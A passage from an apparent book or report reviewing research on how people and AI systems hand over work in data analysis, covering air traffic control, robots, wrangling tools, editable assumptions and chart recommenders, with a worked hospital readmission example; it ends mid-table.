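People who work well together share such things before the moment of transfer. Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*, had six teams of three air traffic controllers manage the same simulated traffic, and coded what they told each other. Controllers volunteered information in 58% of the coded exchanges and asked for it in only 15%. One team that shared its picture of the traffic early had few disagreements later. Another said little at first and had to sort out its differences when the aircraft were already close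 to trouble. Two teams are weak evidence, but the contrast is a reason for an AI to keep a readable record of its choices as it works, so that the analyst doesn't have to reconstruct them all at once.

Automation can also make the person less ready to take over, because it frees them to do something else. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who turned to other tasks while the car drove were less aware of their surroundings than in manual driving. A data analysis has an advantage over a car because it can usually stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and considered handovers hardest in systems that can't shut down, such as an aircraft in the air. Pausing a hospital report only delays it, but this advantage disappears if the AI builds further steps on a doubtful one instead of pausing.

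### Sharing conflicts between controllers and a program

In air traffic control, two aircraft are in conflict if their paths would bring them too close together. Researchers at the University of Valenciennes in France tested whether controllers could share the work of resolving conflicts with a program called SAINTEX. The program could resolve only the simplest conflicts, those between two aircraft in level flight, by turning one aircraft and later returning it to its route.

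*Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996) reports an experiment with nine qualified controllers, who handled 40 to 50 simulated aircraft an hour and about 20 conflicts. Each controller worked once without help and once with each of two ways of sharing conflicts with SAINTEX. In the adaptable version, the controller started with every conflict and could pass the simple ones to SAINTEX or take them back, up to a deadline. In the adaptive version, a computer estimated the demands on the controller and passed simple conflicts to SAINTEX when they exceeded a limit. The controller could not change this allocation.

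Eight of the nine participants rated working without help as the most demanding. Four of them found the adaptive version easiest, and the other four preferred the workload in the adaptable version. The adaptive version seemed safest, with the fewest near misses per conflict, and near misses became rarer as SAINTEX handled a larger share of the conflicts. The ranking of the two versions is uncertain because there were only nine participants and the traffic differed in each run.

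The controllers nevertheless disliked the adaptive version, because they couldn't take a conflict back when SAINTEX's solution wasn't the best. The drawback of the adaptable version was that they had to predict and allocate conflicts as well as solve them.

A sector normally has two controllers, one who guides the aircraft and one who plans the incoming traffic. The researchers next put the planner in charge of deciding who handled each conflict. A program proposed an assignment, and the planner could overrule it. In a trial with three pairs, all the controllers who guided aircraft preferred this arrangement. The planner saw conflicts coming earlier and perhaps had more time. The guiding controllers left about a third of the traffic to SAINTEX but kept checking its work, so their own workload fell by less than a third.

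Looking back on these trials, Debernard and colleagues identified a limitation that better allocation could not fix. SAINTEX analysed two aircraft at a time and followed its own strategy, while a controller might see a third aircraft as part of the same problem. The researchers therefore built a successor, STAR. Controllers gave STAR a strategy, such as turning one aircraft behind another, and it calculated when and how far to turn that aircraft. If the new path created a conflict with another aircraft, STAR added that aircraft to a shared display, where the controllers could change the strategy.

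Three pairs of controllers tested STAR with twice the usual traffic. The workload was significantly higher than without STAR when the guiding controller had to set the strategies too, but not when the planner set them and the guiding controller only had to accept or change them. Flights used slightly more fuel with STAR in two-thirds of the comparisons, because it kept aircraft 12 nautical miles apart instead of the standard six. Controllers often let STAR make the first turn and then sent the aircraft back to its route themselves, sooner than STAR would have. Debernard and colleagues caution that three pairs are too few for reliable statistics.

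In data analysis, the equivalent of STAR would be an AI that asks the analyst for a rule, such as "count transfers as stays that continue elsewhere", and then applies it to the records. The analyst would still choose the rule, because that depends on knowing the hospital, but would hand over its execution.

### A robot with two drivers

In the air traffic trials, only one side at a time could reassign the work. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a robot that could drive itself to a point on a map or be steered by a person with a joypad. Either the person or the software could switch between the two modes at any moment.

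The software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would choose. If *e*<sub>t</sub> is the difference at one reading, the running average is

*E*<sub>t</sub> = 0.06 · *e*<sub>t</sub> + 0.94 · *E*<sub>t−1</sub>.

An early version switched modes whenever this average passed 0.07 metres per second, a threshold that Chiou and colleagues derived from the moments when people had switched in an earlier experiment. A robot that stands still has an error of 0.1, so an average that starts at zero takes 20 readings to pass the threshold. This version switched far too often in a pilot test. The final version used a less abrupt rule and left the driver in control while the robot was reversing, because drivers usually reverse to get out of a tight spot.

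In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one area, sensor noise disrupted the self-driving mode, and in another area the driver had to solve puzzles about rotated objects. In the second experiment, 12 people searched a real office building for hazard signs and victims, with a toy meerkat representing a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. The table gives the average times.

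| Who could switch modes | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (joypad only) | not tested here | 366 seconds |
| The person | 419 seconds | 328 seconds |
| The software | 392 seconds | not tested |
| Either | 374 seconds | 350 seconds |

The mixed version's clear advantage over the 419 seconds in the simulation may simply reflect practice, because the same people set that time seven months earlier. It is fairer to compare the two versions they drove in the same experiment, where letting the person switch as well as the software saved 18 seconds, although practice at switching in the earlier study may have contributed. The software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed run. It mostly served as a backup, and drivers told the researchers they could concentrate on the puzzles because they trusted it to take over if necessary.

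With the real robot, the mixed version was not significantly faster or slower than either alternative, but the person-only version was significantly faster than the joypad alone. Drivers sometimes left the expected route to look more closely at a hazard sign or squeeze past a box that wasn't on the map. The software registered this as a loss of progress and took control, and the driver took it back. Mixed runs averaged 15 switches, compared with nine when only the person could switch. Runs with more switches by the software also took longer (a correlation of 0.68). Competing for control may have slowed drivers down, or the software may have taken control more often from those who were already slow.

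Both experiments used the same switching rule. It worked in the maze because the goal on the map was the driver's actual goal, and it failed in the office when the driver's goal had changed. An analysis tool could easily fail in the same way. If it measured progress by completed steps, it might take over from an analyst who had spent ten minutes reading individual patient records, even though reading them was the best way to discover the transfers.

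### The ironies of automation

The drivers in these experiments had practised shortly before and took control back after minutes, whereas Bainbridge was concerned with operators who might not have controlled a process for months. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves people the rest, including rescue when the automation fails. Operators must then handle an unusual situation, which takes more skill than normal operation, after losing the practice that maintained their skill. Bainbridge feared that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

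Watching the machine doesn't replace practice. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. People also struggle to check a computer that works faster and weighs more factors than they can. If they have to check its decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a pace they can follow, even if others would be technically better.

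Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Dropping the 100 undated stays similarly hid a gap in the data, because the resulting percentage gave no sign of it. An analysis that stopped with an error message would have been more useful, even if it looked less impressive.

Bainbridge's suggested remedies were a short period of manual control in each shift or practice on a simulator. A hospital could have its analysts occasionally do an analysis by hand, using data that includes some awkward records. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice on the job. Training may therefore matter most where the AI rarely fails, although the expense may seem hardest to justify there.

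In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested the underlying trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant automating at a higher level, at a later stage of the work, or both. The researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by automation and by performance, then measured how closely the two rankings matched on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

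| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse recovery from failures. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the farther it falls. They found no degree of automation that improved routine performance without worsening recovery, so aiming for a medium level does not avoid the trade-off.

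The harm seemed to grow most when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Across the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with recovery was −0.90. That figure is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six measured recovery after a breakdown, and both came from members of the same team. A plausible explanation is that people who still choose the action have to keep thinking about the situation, so they are better prepared when the automation stops.

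For the hospital, the boundary would fall between an AI that reports how many stays have no discharge date and one that decides what to do with them. But in these experiments, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped working and the person had to resume the task, whereas the hospital AI kept working and was wrong. The results on awareness, which in some experiments included people following bad advice, are closer to the hospital case. Five experiments found that more automation reduced awareness, four found no effect, and two found that it increased awareness.

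Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should study complex systems directly and derive design principles from what they find. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and the method used rankings, which discard the size of each effect. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model and argues that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can answer some of the criticism. The general direction of the trade-off seems well supported, but its size in a hospital's data office is unknown.

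### Is the pair better than the better partner?

A person and an AI working together can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, most of which used non-generative AI. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever partner was better alone.

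The losses occurred in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that required people to create something, such as a text, showed significantly greater gains. The combination tended to beat both people and the AI when people outperformed the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to follow advice on it.

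The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments, extracts the numbers and updates the analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). As of October 26, 2026, the analysis covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all about generative AI. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of the better partner, meaning the person or the AI alone, whichever scored higher. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, and leaving out eight outliers among them reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pair, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck. Even so, the two analyses have almost no experiments in common, and both show pairs doing better than people alone but worse than the better partner.

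One of the new results seems to contradict the old ones because it uses a different baseline. In the 2026 analysis, combinations beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the better partner, but not when the person was. Suppose a person scores 60, an AI 80 and the two together 72. Working together raises the person's score by 12 points but lowers the AI's by 8. A manager who compares analysts with and without the AI would see only the gain.

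The difference between deciding and creating may have a similar explanation. In the 2026 data, AI alone significantly outperformed people on decisions, while the two performed more alike on creative tasks, so adding the weaker partner could lower performance more on decisions. Data analysis involves both creative tasks, such as coming up with hypotheses and charts, and decisions, such as which records to exclude, so an average for "data analysis" might hide opposite effects.

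Combinations also did better in both comparisons when the person and the AI divided the labour, for example by taking different subtasks. This result is the most relevant to handovers, but it is a correlation across experiments, and researchers may have divided the work mainly in tasks that were easy to divide. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test, and they did not correct for the number of factors they examined.

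### Handing over case by case

The division of labour can be as fine as a single case. In learning to defer, a method that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), a model learns both to answer and to pass, taking into account how well the person it passes to is likely to do. In its simplest form, the model should pass on a case if

P(the person is right) − *c* > P(the model is right),

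where *c* is the cost of the person's time, on the same scale. This differs from passing on every case where the model has little confidence, because the person may be even worse at some of those. The invented figures below show the difference for 100 choices in hospital analyses.

| Kind of choice | Number | AI is right | Analyst is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine data cleaning | 70 | 95% | 90% |
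| What the hospital's codes mean | 20 | 50% | 90% |
| Advanced statistics | 10 | 60% | 40% |

The AI alone would get 82.5 choices right on average, and the analyst alone 85. If the AI passed on everything where its chance of being right was below 70%, the total would be 88.5. If it kept the statistics and passed on only the codes, the total would be 90.5, and the analyst would have 20 choices to make instead of 30. (With a cost *c* above 0.4, the AI should keep the codes too.)

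The method needs a record of how the person did on similar cases, and the record goes out of date when staff change. The model must also classify each case correctly. The AI would probably have treated the blank discharge dates as routine cleaning and handled them itself. Xu and colleagues' confidence rule brought little improvement for the same reason.

Giving a case to both a person and an AI may not work better than giving it to only one of them, even if both have useful information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient. The context improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not always do so.

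The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also failed to allow for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and an AI both see the same faint shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had seen something different. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, the best system would assign most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

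This is a strong argument against having an expert review everything an AI produces. It applies less clearly to help that leaves the verdict to the person, such as the quotations that Jain and colleagues showed their raters. Assigning a case to one party also means the other can't catch errors in it, which is a serious loss when checking is quick. If an analyst can check in two minutes whether a list of excluded stays contains only transfers, they should see the list, even if the AI is usually right about exclusions.

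### When a transfer helped

The party taking over didn't have to perform better overall. SAINTEX could solve far fewer kinds of conflict than any controller, but it could take simple ones when the controller had too many. The radiologists' advantage came from the patient's history. In both cases the transfer was worthwhile for a particular piece of work, which no one could have identified just by ranking people against machines in general.

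Arranging the transfer also had to take less effort than it saved. The planner was therefore better placed to do it than the controller, who was already busy with the conflicts, because the planner could allocate them before they became urgent. The equivalent in data analysis is to agree before the run which choices the AI must hand over. A project lead could do this for several analysts.

When either side can take control, they need a way to settle disagreements. Chiou and colleagues propose that the software explain why it proposes a switch and let the driver refuse in the middle of a manoeuvre. In a critical situation, they propose that the software be able to insist. An analysis is rarely urgent enough to justify the AI insisting. If the analyst is still reading records, the AI can prepare the next step without applying it.

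Finally, the receiver has to get enough information to use their advantage. Suppose the AI would handle the blank dates correctly 70% of the time, and an analyst would do so 90% of the time with the list of stays and a few minutes to look at it, but only 60% of the time with a bare request for approval. If *k* is the chance that the analyst gets the list and the time, the handover improves the result when

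0.9 · *k* + 0.6 · (1 − *k*) > 0.7,

which means that *k* must exceed one-third. A handover at five o'clock on the day of the managers' meeting might not meet even that modest standard. The AI therefore needs something safe to do if nobody takes over in time, such as reporting only on the dated stays.

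## Assistants that propose data-analysis steps

Data usually needs tidying, or "wrangling", before anyone can calculate a figure such as a readmission rate. Wrangling includes splitting columns, filling gaps and removing stray headings. In *Proactive Wrangling*, Guo, Kandel and colleagues (2011) tested a program that proposed wrangling steps without waiting for a request.

Proactive Wrangler extended Wrangler, an earlier tool that suggested changes to a table only in response to what the user selected. Someone who clicked on a column got a list of changes that might apply to it, could preview each one, and ended up with a script that would repeat the cleaning on other data. Proactive Wrangler also examined the table continually and could suggest a step before the user had selected anything.

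### Scoring a table

A program that suggests steps unasked needs some idea of where the user is heading. Guo and colleagues assumed that most people want a table their statistics software can read, with one record in each row and one kind of value in each column. They measured how far a table was from that form with the score

*S* = (1 − average *H*) + (*E* + *D*) / (number of cells).

*H* measures how uniform a column is. It is the sum of the squared shares of each data type in the column. A column with 75% numbers and 25% dates has an *H* of 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and a column with a single type has an *H* of 1. *E* is the number of empty cells, and *D* counts commas, colons and other marks that suggest a cell holds several values. A perfect table scores zero. The program tried each candidate step, discarded those that made the score worse, and ranked the rest by how much they improved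 it.

The score has no penalty for losing data, so deleting every cell but one can produce a table with a perfect score. The hospital AI's mistake would also have improved the score. If the hospital's file has 1,000 stays and five columns, the 100 blank discharge dates add 100/5,000, or 0.02, to the score, and deleting those stays removes that 0.02.

Guo and colleagues ruled out most destructive steps instead of adding a penalty for them. With a penalty, the program would still have had to generate and score every one. Proactive Wrangler could suggest deleting a column only if it was empty, and a row only if at least 75% of its cells were. It suggested filling gaps only where at least half of a row or column was blank. It would have left the 100 stays alone, since each lacked only one value, and the analyst would have had to decide what to do with them without the program's help.

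The researchers tried the program on 20 datasets, from government statistics to apartment listings. They wrote an ideal cleaning script for each by hand, then followed the program's proposals whenever those led towards the same result. Of the 73 steps they needed, 39 came from proactive suggestions, and in 30 of those cases the best suggestion was listed first. Proactive suggestions were enough to clean six of the tables, while five got no useful proposals. These results are close to a best case, because the people choosing among the suggestions had designed the program and knew what the finished table should look like.

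### Ignoring a suggestion, then choosing it

Sixteen students with programming experience then cleaned four small tables each, two with proactive suggestions and two without. They had a printout of the finished table as a target. The proactive suggestions saved no time. When they were available, participants used an average of 1.16 of them per task, compared with 4.9 reactive suggestions.

Five of the 16 participants never previewed a proactive suggestion, and all five later ran a step that the program had already proposed. Seven previewed a useful suggestion, dismissed it, then selected something in the table and chose the same step from the reactive list. One participant needed only one more step to finish, and it was the only proactive suggestion on the screen. He experimented for another 86 seconds before he found the step himself, then said, "A proactive suggestion would have really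 helped me here!"

This is under-reliance, but the participants can't have thought the steps were bad, because they later used them. Guo and colleagues suggest that some people didn't notice the list and others wanted to stay in charge. Several already disliked software that offers help, such as the Office paperclip. Participants may also have lacked the experience to recognise a good step. If so, proactive suggestions would help experts more than novices, and the researchers did find them useful in their own work. Or people may have trusted a step more after exploring the alternatives.

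Guo and colleagues changed the design halfway through the study. For the first eight participants, the proactive suggestions disappeared as soon as the participant selected anything, and four of them used one. For the other eight, the program added its top three proactive suggestions to the end of the reactive list, and seven used one. The researchers think people may judge a suggestion more favourably when it seems to respond to something they did.

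That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that wide would appear about 28% of the time even if the redesign made no difference. The new design also kept the suggestions on screen for longer, which gave people more chances to use them, and it didn't make anyone significantly faster. Still, an assistant could easily hold back a note about blank discharge dates until the analyst clicks on that column, though this wouldn't help an analyst who types a one-line request and never opens the table.

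### Assumptions that people can edit

Language models can propose a whole analysis at once, which leaves the analyst much more to check. Gu and colleagues published two experiments on this in 2024. In one, a hidden person played the assistant and gave 13 analysts suggestions for planning an analysis. How helpful the analysts found a suggestion depended on the context.

In the other, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, 22 analysts checked analyses that an AI had carried out. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports that many of them moved back and forth between a table and the code that produced it. The analysts' backgrounds affected where they looked. Those comfortable with code read it, while others preferred explanations in words, or went back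 to the original data when they couldn't tell where a result came from.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Replies averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, and 36 of the participants' 301 prompts corrected something the AI had assumed. The researchers then built two interfaces that display such assumptions before the code runs and let people edit them.

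The "phasewise" interface covers the whole task at once. It lists short assumptions under each relevant column, paired with the actions that follow from them, then shows a plan, and then the code. The "stepwise" interface takes the task one small goal at a time and shows the assumptions and code for each. For comparison, the researchers built an ordinary chat assistant, which listed its assumptions but immediately ran code for the entire task.

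Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each interface. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI, GPT-4 Turbo, got every task wrong in ten trial runs. They told participants that they were responsible for finding the mistakes.

| Interface | Times people declared a task finished with errors left | Average time on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 13 | 543 seconds |
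| Phasewise | 10 | 658 seconds |
| Stepwise | 8 | 588 seconds |

On 31 occasions across 108 task sessions, people thought they had finished but the analysis was still wrong. They felt significantly more in control with the two new interfaces and found it easier to check the AI's work, but the differences in the table are not statistically significant. The counts lean towards the new interfaces, and a study with 36 sessions per interface could easily miss a moderate improvement. The study does show that people's sense of control is a poor substitute for counting errors. The same caution applies to *MUSE* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting data-science agents that seemed to make users more efficient, confident and trusting.

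Individual sessions suggest how a visible assumption can help. One participant said they would "just go with it" when using the chat assistant, whose assumptions were fixed. Another asked about an unfamiliar function in the code and discovered that it was replacing missing values with "Unknown", which was not what they wanted.

When someone changed an early assumption, the system regenerated everything after it and discarded any later edits, so some participants avoided going back. People should therefore see the important assumptions at the start, before they have made edits they could lose.

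### A question before the script

*AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes two simple ways for an assistant to handle an ambiguous request: stating the assumptions it made or asking the user. *Dango* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a data-wrangling assistant that asks. Users demonstrate a change in a table or describe it in words, and if the AI finds the request unclear, it asks a multiple-choice question before writing the script. For example, someone who wants to delete rows with "an excessive amount of missing values" has to say what percentage is excessive.

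Thirty-eight participants, from novices to experienced programmers, each tried three versions of Dango on different tasks. The most basic version summarised its script in a paragraph. The second explained the script step by step and let people edit each step, and the full version added the questions.

Adding questions to the step-by-step version cut the average time by 32%, to three and a half minutes. With the questions, the first script was wrong in 34% of sessions, compared with 49% without them and 57% with the basic version. The AI asked roughly one question per session, so these gains required little effort from the user.

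However, the participants had read a description of the result they were supposed to produce, so they could answer any question the AI asked. The experimenter also rejected wrong scripts, so no participant could finish with an unnoticed error. The experiment therefore shows that questions help people explain what they already know, but not whether questions help people who have misunderstood their data.

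The answers an assistant offers with its questions also matter. When two of the researchers tried Dango on 24 further tasks, they had to type their own answers to about a quarter of its questions. If the hospital AI asked whether a blank discharge date meant "record incomplete" or "patient still here", a busy analyst might pick one of those even if the right answer was "transferred".

Dango ran on GPT-4o-mini, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models have superseded both, so the two studies' figures for how often the AI was wrong are out of date. Their findings about how people check the AI's work will probably last longer.

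### Errors in the code, the data and the domain

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, an evaluation of AI in clinical data analysis, describes the stages at which expert oversight is needed as poorly defined. One way to clarify them is to sort errors by what a person must look at or know to recognise them.

| Where the error shows | Example | Who can recognise it |
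|---|---|---|
| In the code | The script calculates a rate for one ward but never filters out the others | Anyone who can read the code and knows the request |
| In the data | The script compares two columns of tags, but one column uses capitals and the other doesn't | Anyone who looks at the values |
| Only with domain knowledge | The script treats a blank date as an incomplete record, but it means a transfer | Someone who knows how the hospital records its stays |

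Kazemitabaar and colleagues picked tasks that needed no special domain knowledge, so the errors their participants overlooked were in the code or the data. The participants were experienced Python users, who ought to be good at finding such errors, and they knew there might be some. They might well have missed more if only a specialist could have recognised the errors.

Software can help with some errors that show in the code. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) presents an interface that connects each of an AI's statements to the analysis behind it. In one experiment, the researchers planted errors in four of ten statements. In some, the code was right but the AI described the result wrongly, and in others the code lacked a filter. The interface marked these inconsistencies in red. It would not have marked anything at the hospital, where the code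 ran as intended and the 10% rate followed correctly from it.

The checks people usually make wouldn't have been much better. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) asked 18 people who work in data visualization how they check a language model's output. Eight look for visible errors, five spot-check a few values and five look at descriptive statistics, while only three go back to the raw data and two read the code. A readmission rate of 10% doesn't look wrong. Spot checks of the records the AI used wouldn't have turned up any undated stays, because the AI had already removed them all. Comparing the number of records before and after would have shown that some were missing.

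### What current models miss

Newer models still make domain errors, even when their code is sound. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on data where past decisions had affected the outcomes. In one task, child-welfare workers need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody investigates. But the records include investigated cases, in which families may have received help that lowered the risk. A predictive model trained on all the records can therefore underestimate the risk when nobody investigates. One remedy is to train it only on the cases that workers didn't investigate.

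The researchers gave each AI a description of the task and the data. The table shows how often the five newest AIs, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote code that predicted the right thing.

| Task | Description only | With an explanation of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 34 of 150 | all or nearly all |
| Health care | 3 of 150 | all or nearly all |
| Job training | 117 of 150 | all or nearly all |

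The explanation described in plain language how the past decisions affected the outcomes and when people would use the predictions, without naming a statistical method. With it, the five newest models got 448 of 450 responses right, while the six older ones got only 51% to 57% right, depending on the task. An expert who writes a few sentences about the setting can therefore prevent an error that would be hard to find later. But the explanation nearly gave away the answer, and the expert has to realise that the AI needs this particular information.

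The text that came with the code was often more informative than the code. In 86 of the 150 child-welfare responses without the explanation, the AI mentioned the problem but didn't fix it, and in 63 of those 86 it said outright that the code didn't estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. An analyst who read the caveats would have caught many of these errors in a minute or two. Only five of the 450 responses without the explanation misleadingly claimed to have estimated the right quantity. The study tested only the AI's responses, so it doesn't show how many analysts would read the caveats or act on them.

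Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten scientists who study how cells are arranged in tissue use Claude Science on their own data for about an hour each. The system ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. All ten checked its work by looking at images of the tissue and said an explanation and code would not be enough for them to trust a result they couldn't see.

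The scientists' knowledge was often useful. One knew that an antibody had run out during the experiment, which explained why the agent had flagged one of the image channels. Another noticed from the images that they had given the agent the wrong channel order.

But experts can also explain an error away. One scientist knew that tissue varies, so the unusually large cells in the agent's output looked plausible: "Okay, these are just big cells." In fact, the agent had picked an unsuitable method for finding the cells' edges. The same scientist later named large cells as a reason to question a result.

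Checking could also take a long time. That scientist wanted to inspect the cells in a familiar image viewer, and getting it to work took 24 minutes after the first attempt failed, in a session of about an hour. Eight of the ten scientists had trouble following what the agent was doing. Hugie and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the scientists caught or missed, so there is no detection rate to compare with the 31 premature finishes in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment.

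Anthropic found in usage data from its agent Claude Code that people with expertise in the subject of a task succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Coding skill did not have the same effect. The data are observational and cover only the company's own users, and the experts may have chosen different tasks.

### Choices that aren't errors

Experts have less to catch when an AI chooses among several reasonable methods. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents opposing personas, and their conclusions from the same data diverged. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then judged 40 of the analyses from summaries of the methods. Each analysis had three reviewers, and in 31 cases two of the three found no major error. Reviewing the analyses one at a time wouldn't have revealed that the personas had steered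 them. (Picking out patterns from many charts can also produce false findings, as "Assistants that choose charts" describes.)

### Exposing the 100 stays

The code and the data contained evidence of the hospital's mistake, but recognising it took domain knowledge. A good display would highlight the exclusion for someone who knows about transfers and take as little of their time as possible. The times below are rough guesses.

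| Display | What the analyst would see | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| The code | A line that removes rows with no discharge date | 5 minutes |
| A count after each step | 1,000 stays, then 900 | 10 seconds |
| Assumptions for each column | Blank date means incomplete record, so drop the row | 10 seconds, or 5 minutes for a list of 30 |
| A multiple-choice question | "What does a blank discharge date mean?" | 20 seconds |
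| A range for the answer | Between 9% and 19%, depending on the undated stays | 10 seconds |

The column assumption states the false belief, so an analyst who knows about the transfers would probably object to it at once. This makes it the best single display for that analyst. The count is quicker to scan than a list of 30 assumptions, but it shows only that stays have disappeared, not why. An analyst who doesn't know about the transfers could read the assumption and agree with it.

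The range is more useful to that second analyst. The rate would be 9% (90 of 1,000) if none of the 100 undated stays ended in readmission, and 19% (190 of 1,000) if all of them did. Even without knowing what a blank date means, the analyst can see that the answer depends heavily on it and that it may be worth calling the ward. The range also includes the true rate of 13%.

Ranges could also help with long lists of assumptions. Checking 30 assumptions at ten seconds each takes five minutes, and an analyst who had to do this for every request would soon start to skim. If the AI used the ranges to list the assumptions that could change the result most first, the analyst could check three or four and leave the rest. A choice that could move the rate by ten percentage points would rank well above one that affects two records.

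A second AI could do some of the checking, but it may be weakest at catching omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The hospital's report similarly gave a rate without mentioning the excluded stays. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the results don't show how much time people would lose to them.

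Counts and ranges work here because software can easily find a blank cell. They would not help with a column that is full but misleading. If the hospital entered the transfer date as the discharge date, all 1,000 stays would have a date, so the count would not fall and nothing would prompt the AI to calculate a range. The analyst would have to rely on a written description of the column, or on someone who knows how the ward fills it in.

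## Assistants that choose charts

An AI that draws a chart has to choose which variables to show, which rows to include, how to summarise them and which type of chart to use. Suppose the hospital AI follows its readmission rate with a bar chart comparing two wards. Because it has already dropped the 100 undated stays, it plots 45 readmissions among 450 stays for each ward, and both bars show 10%. If all 100 dropped stays came from the second ward, that ward's true rate is 85 of 550, or about 15%. Dropping those rows has hidden a difference that the managers would want to know about.

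The other choices can matter as much. A few very long stays could make one ward look slower than another on a chart of mean stays, although a chart of medians would show no difference. An axis that runs from 9% to 11% makes half a percentage point look large. Adding a variable can reverse a pattern. In 1973, men who applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, were more likely to get in than women. In most of the largest departments, however, women were more likely to get in, as Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues recount in *Towards Sustainable Insights or why polygamy is bad for you*.

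A chart chosen by an AI doesn't show the alternatives that the AI passed over, and there are usually many. A table with 15 variables allows 575 different sets of one, two or three variables, even before anyone chooses which rows to include, how to summarize them or what type of chart to draw. Nobody would look through them all, so any program that offers charts has to leave most of them out.

### From whole charts to partial ones

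*Voyager* (Wongsuphasawat, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) is a program that designs whole charts for people to browse. When someone opens a table, it shows a summary of each variable. If they select horsepower in a table about cars, it draws horsepower in several ways, then pairs it with other variables, such as the number of cylinders. It adds only one unselected variable at a time, to keep the gallery manageable.

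Voyager uses written rules to choose a chart's form. For quantities, the rules rank position along an axis above size, and size above colour. Some rules exist for the sake of the gallery. For example, a single coloured scatter plot ranks above a row of small separate plots because it takes up less space. Users could open a chart to see other forms, but those who didn't would not know that screen space had influenced the choice.

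With Voyager, people could pick variables and summaries but couldn't specify a chart themselves. *Voyager 2* (Wongsuphasawat, Qu and colleagues, 2017) instead has the user start by building a chart by hand, and lets them leave any part of it open. For example, someone with a table of cars can put country of origin on one axis and a "wildcard" on the other, and the program draws one chart for each quantity in the table. It also suggests charts related to the one on the screen, such as the same chart with a variable added. The user therefore keeps the initiative for the parts they care about and leaves the rest to the program.

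The two user studies had almost the same design. In each, 16 people explored two unfamiliar tables, one about films and one about aircraft hitting wildlife, for up to half an hour per table. They used the new program for one table and, for the other, PoleStar, a manual tool modelled on the commercial program Tableau.

| Average per session | Voyager | Manual tool, same study | Voyager 2 | Manual tool, same study |
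|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different sets of variables on the screen | 100 | 31 | 102 | 23 |
| Different sets people interacted with | 41 | 27 | 41 | 17 |

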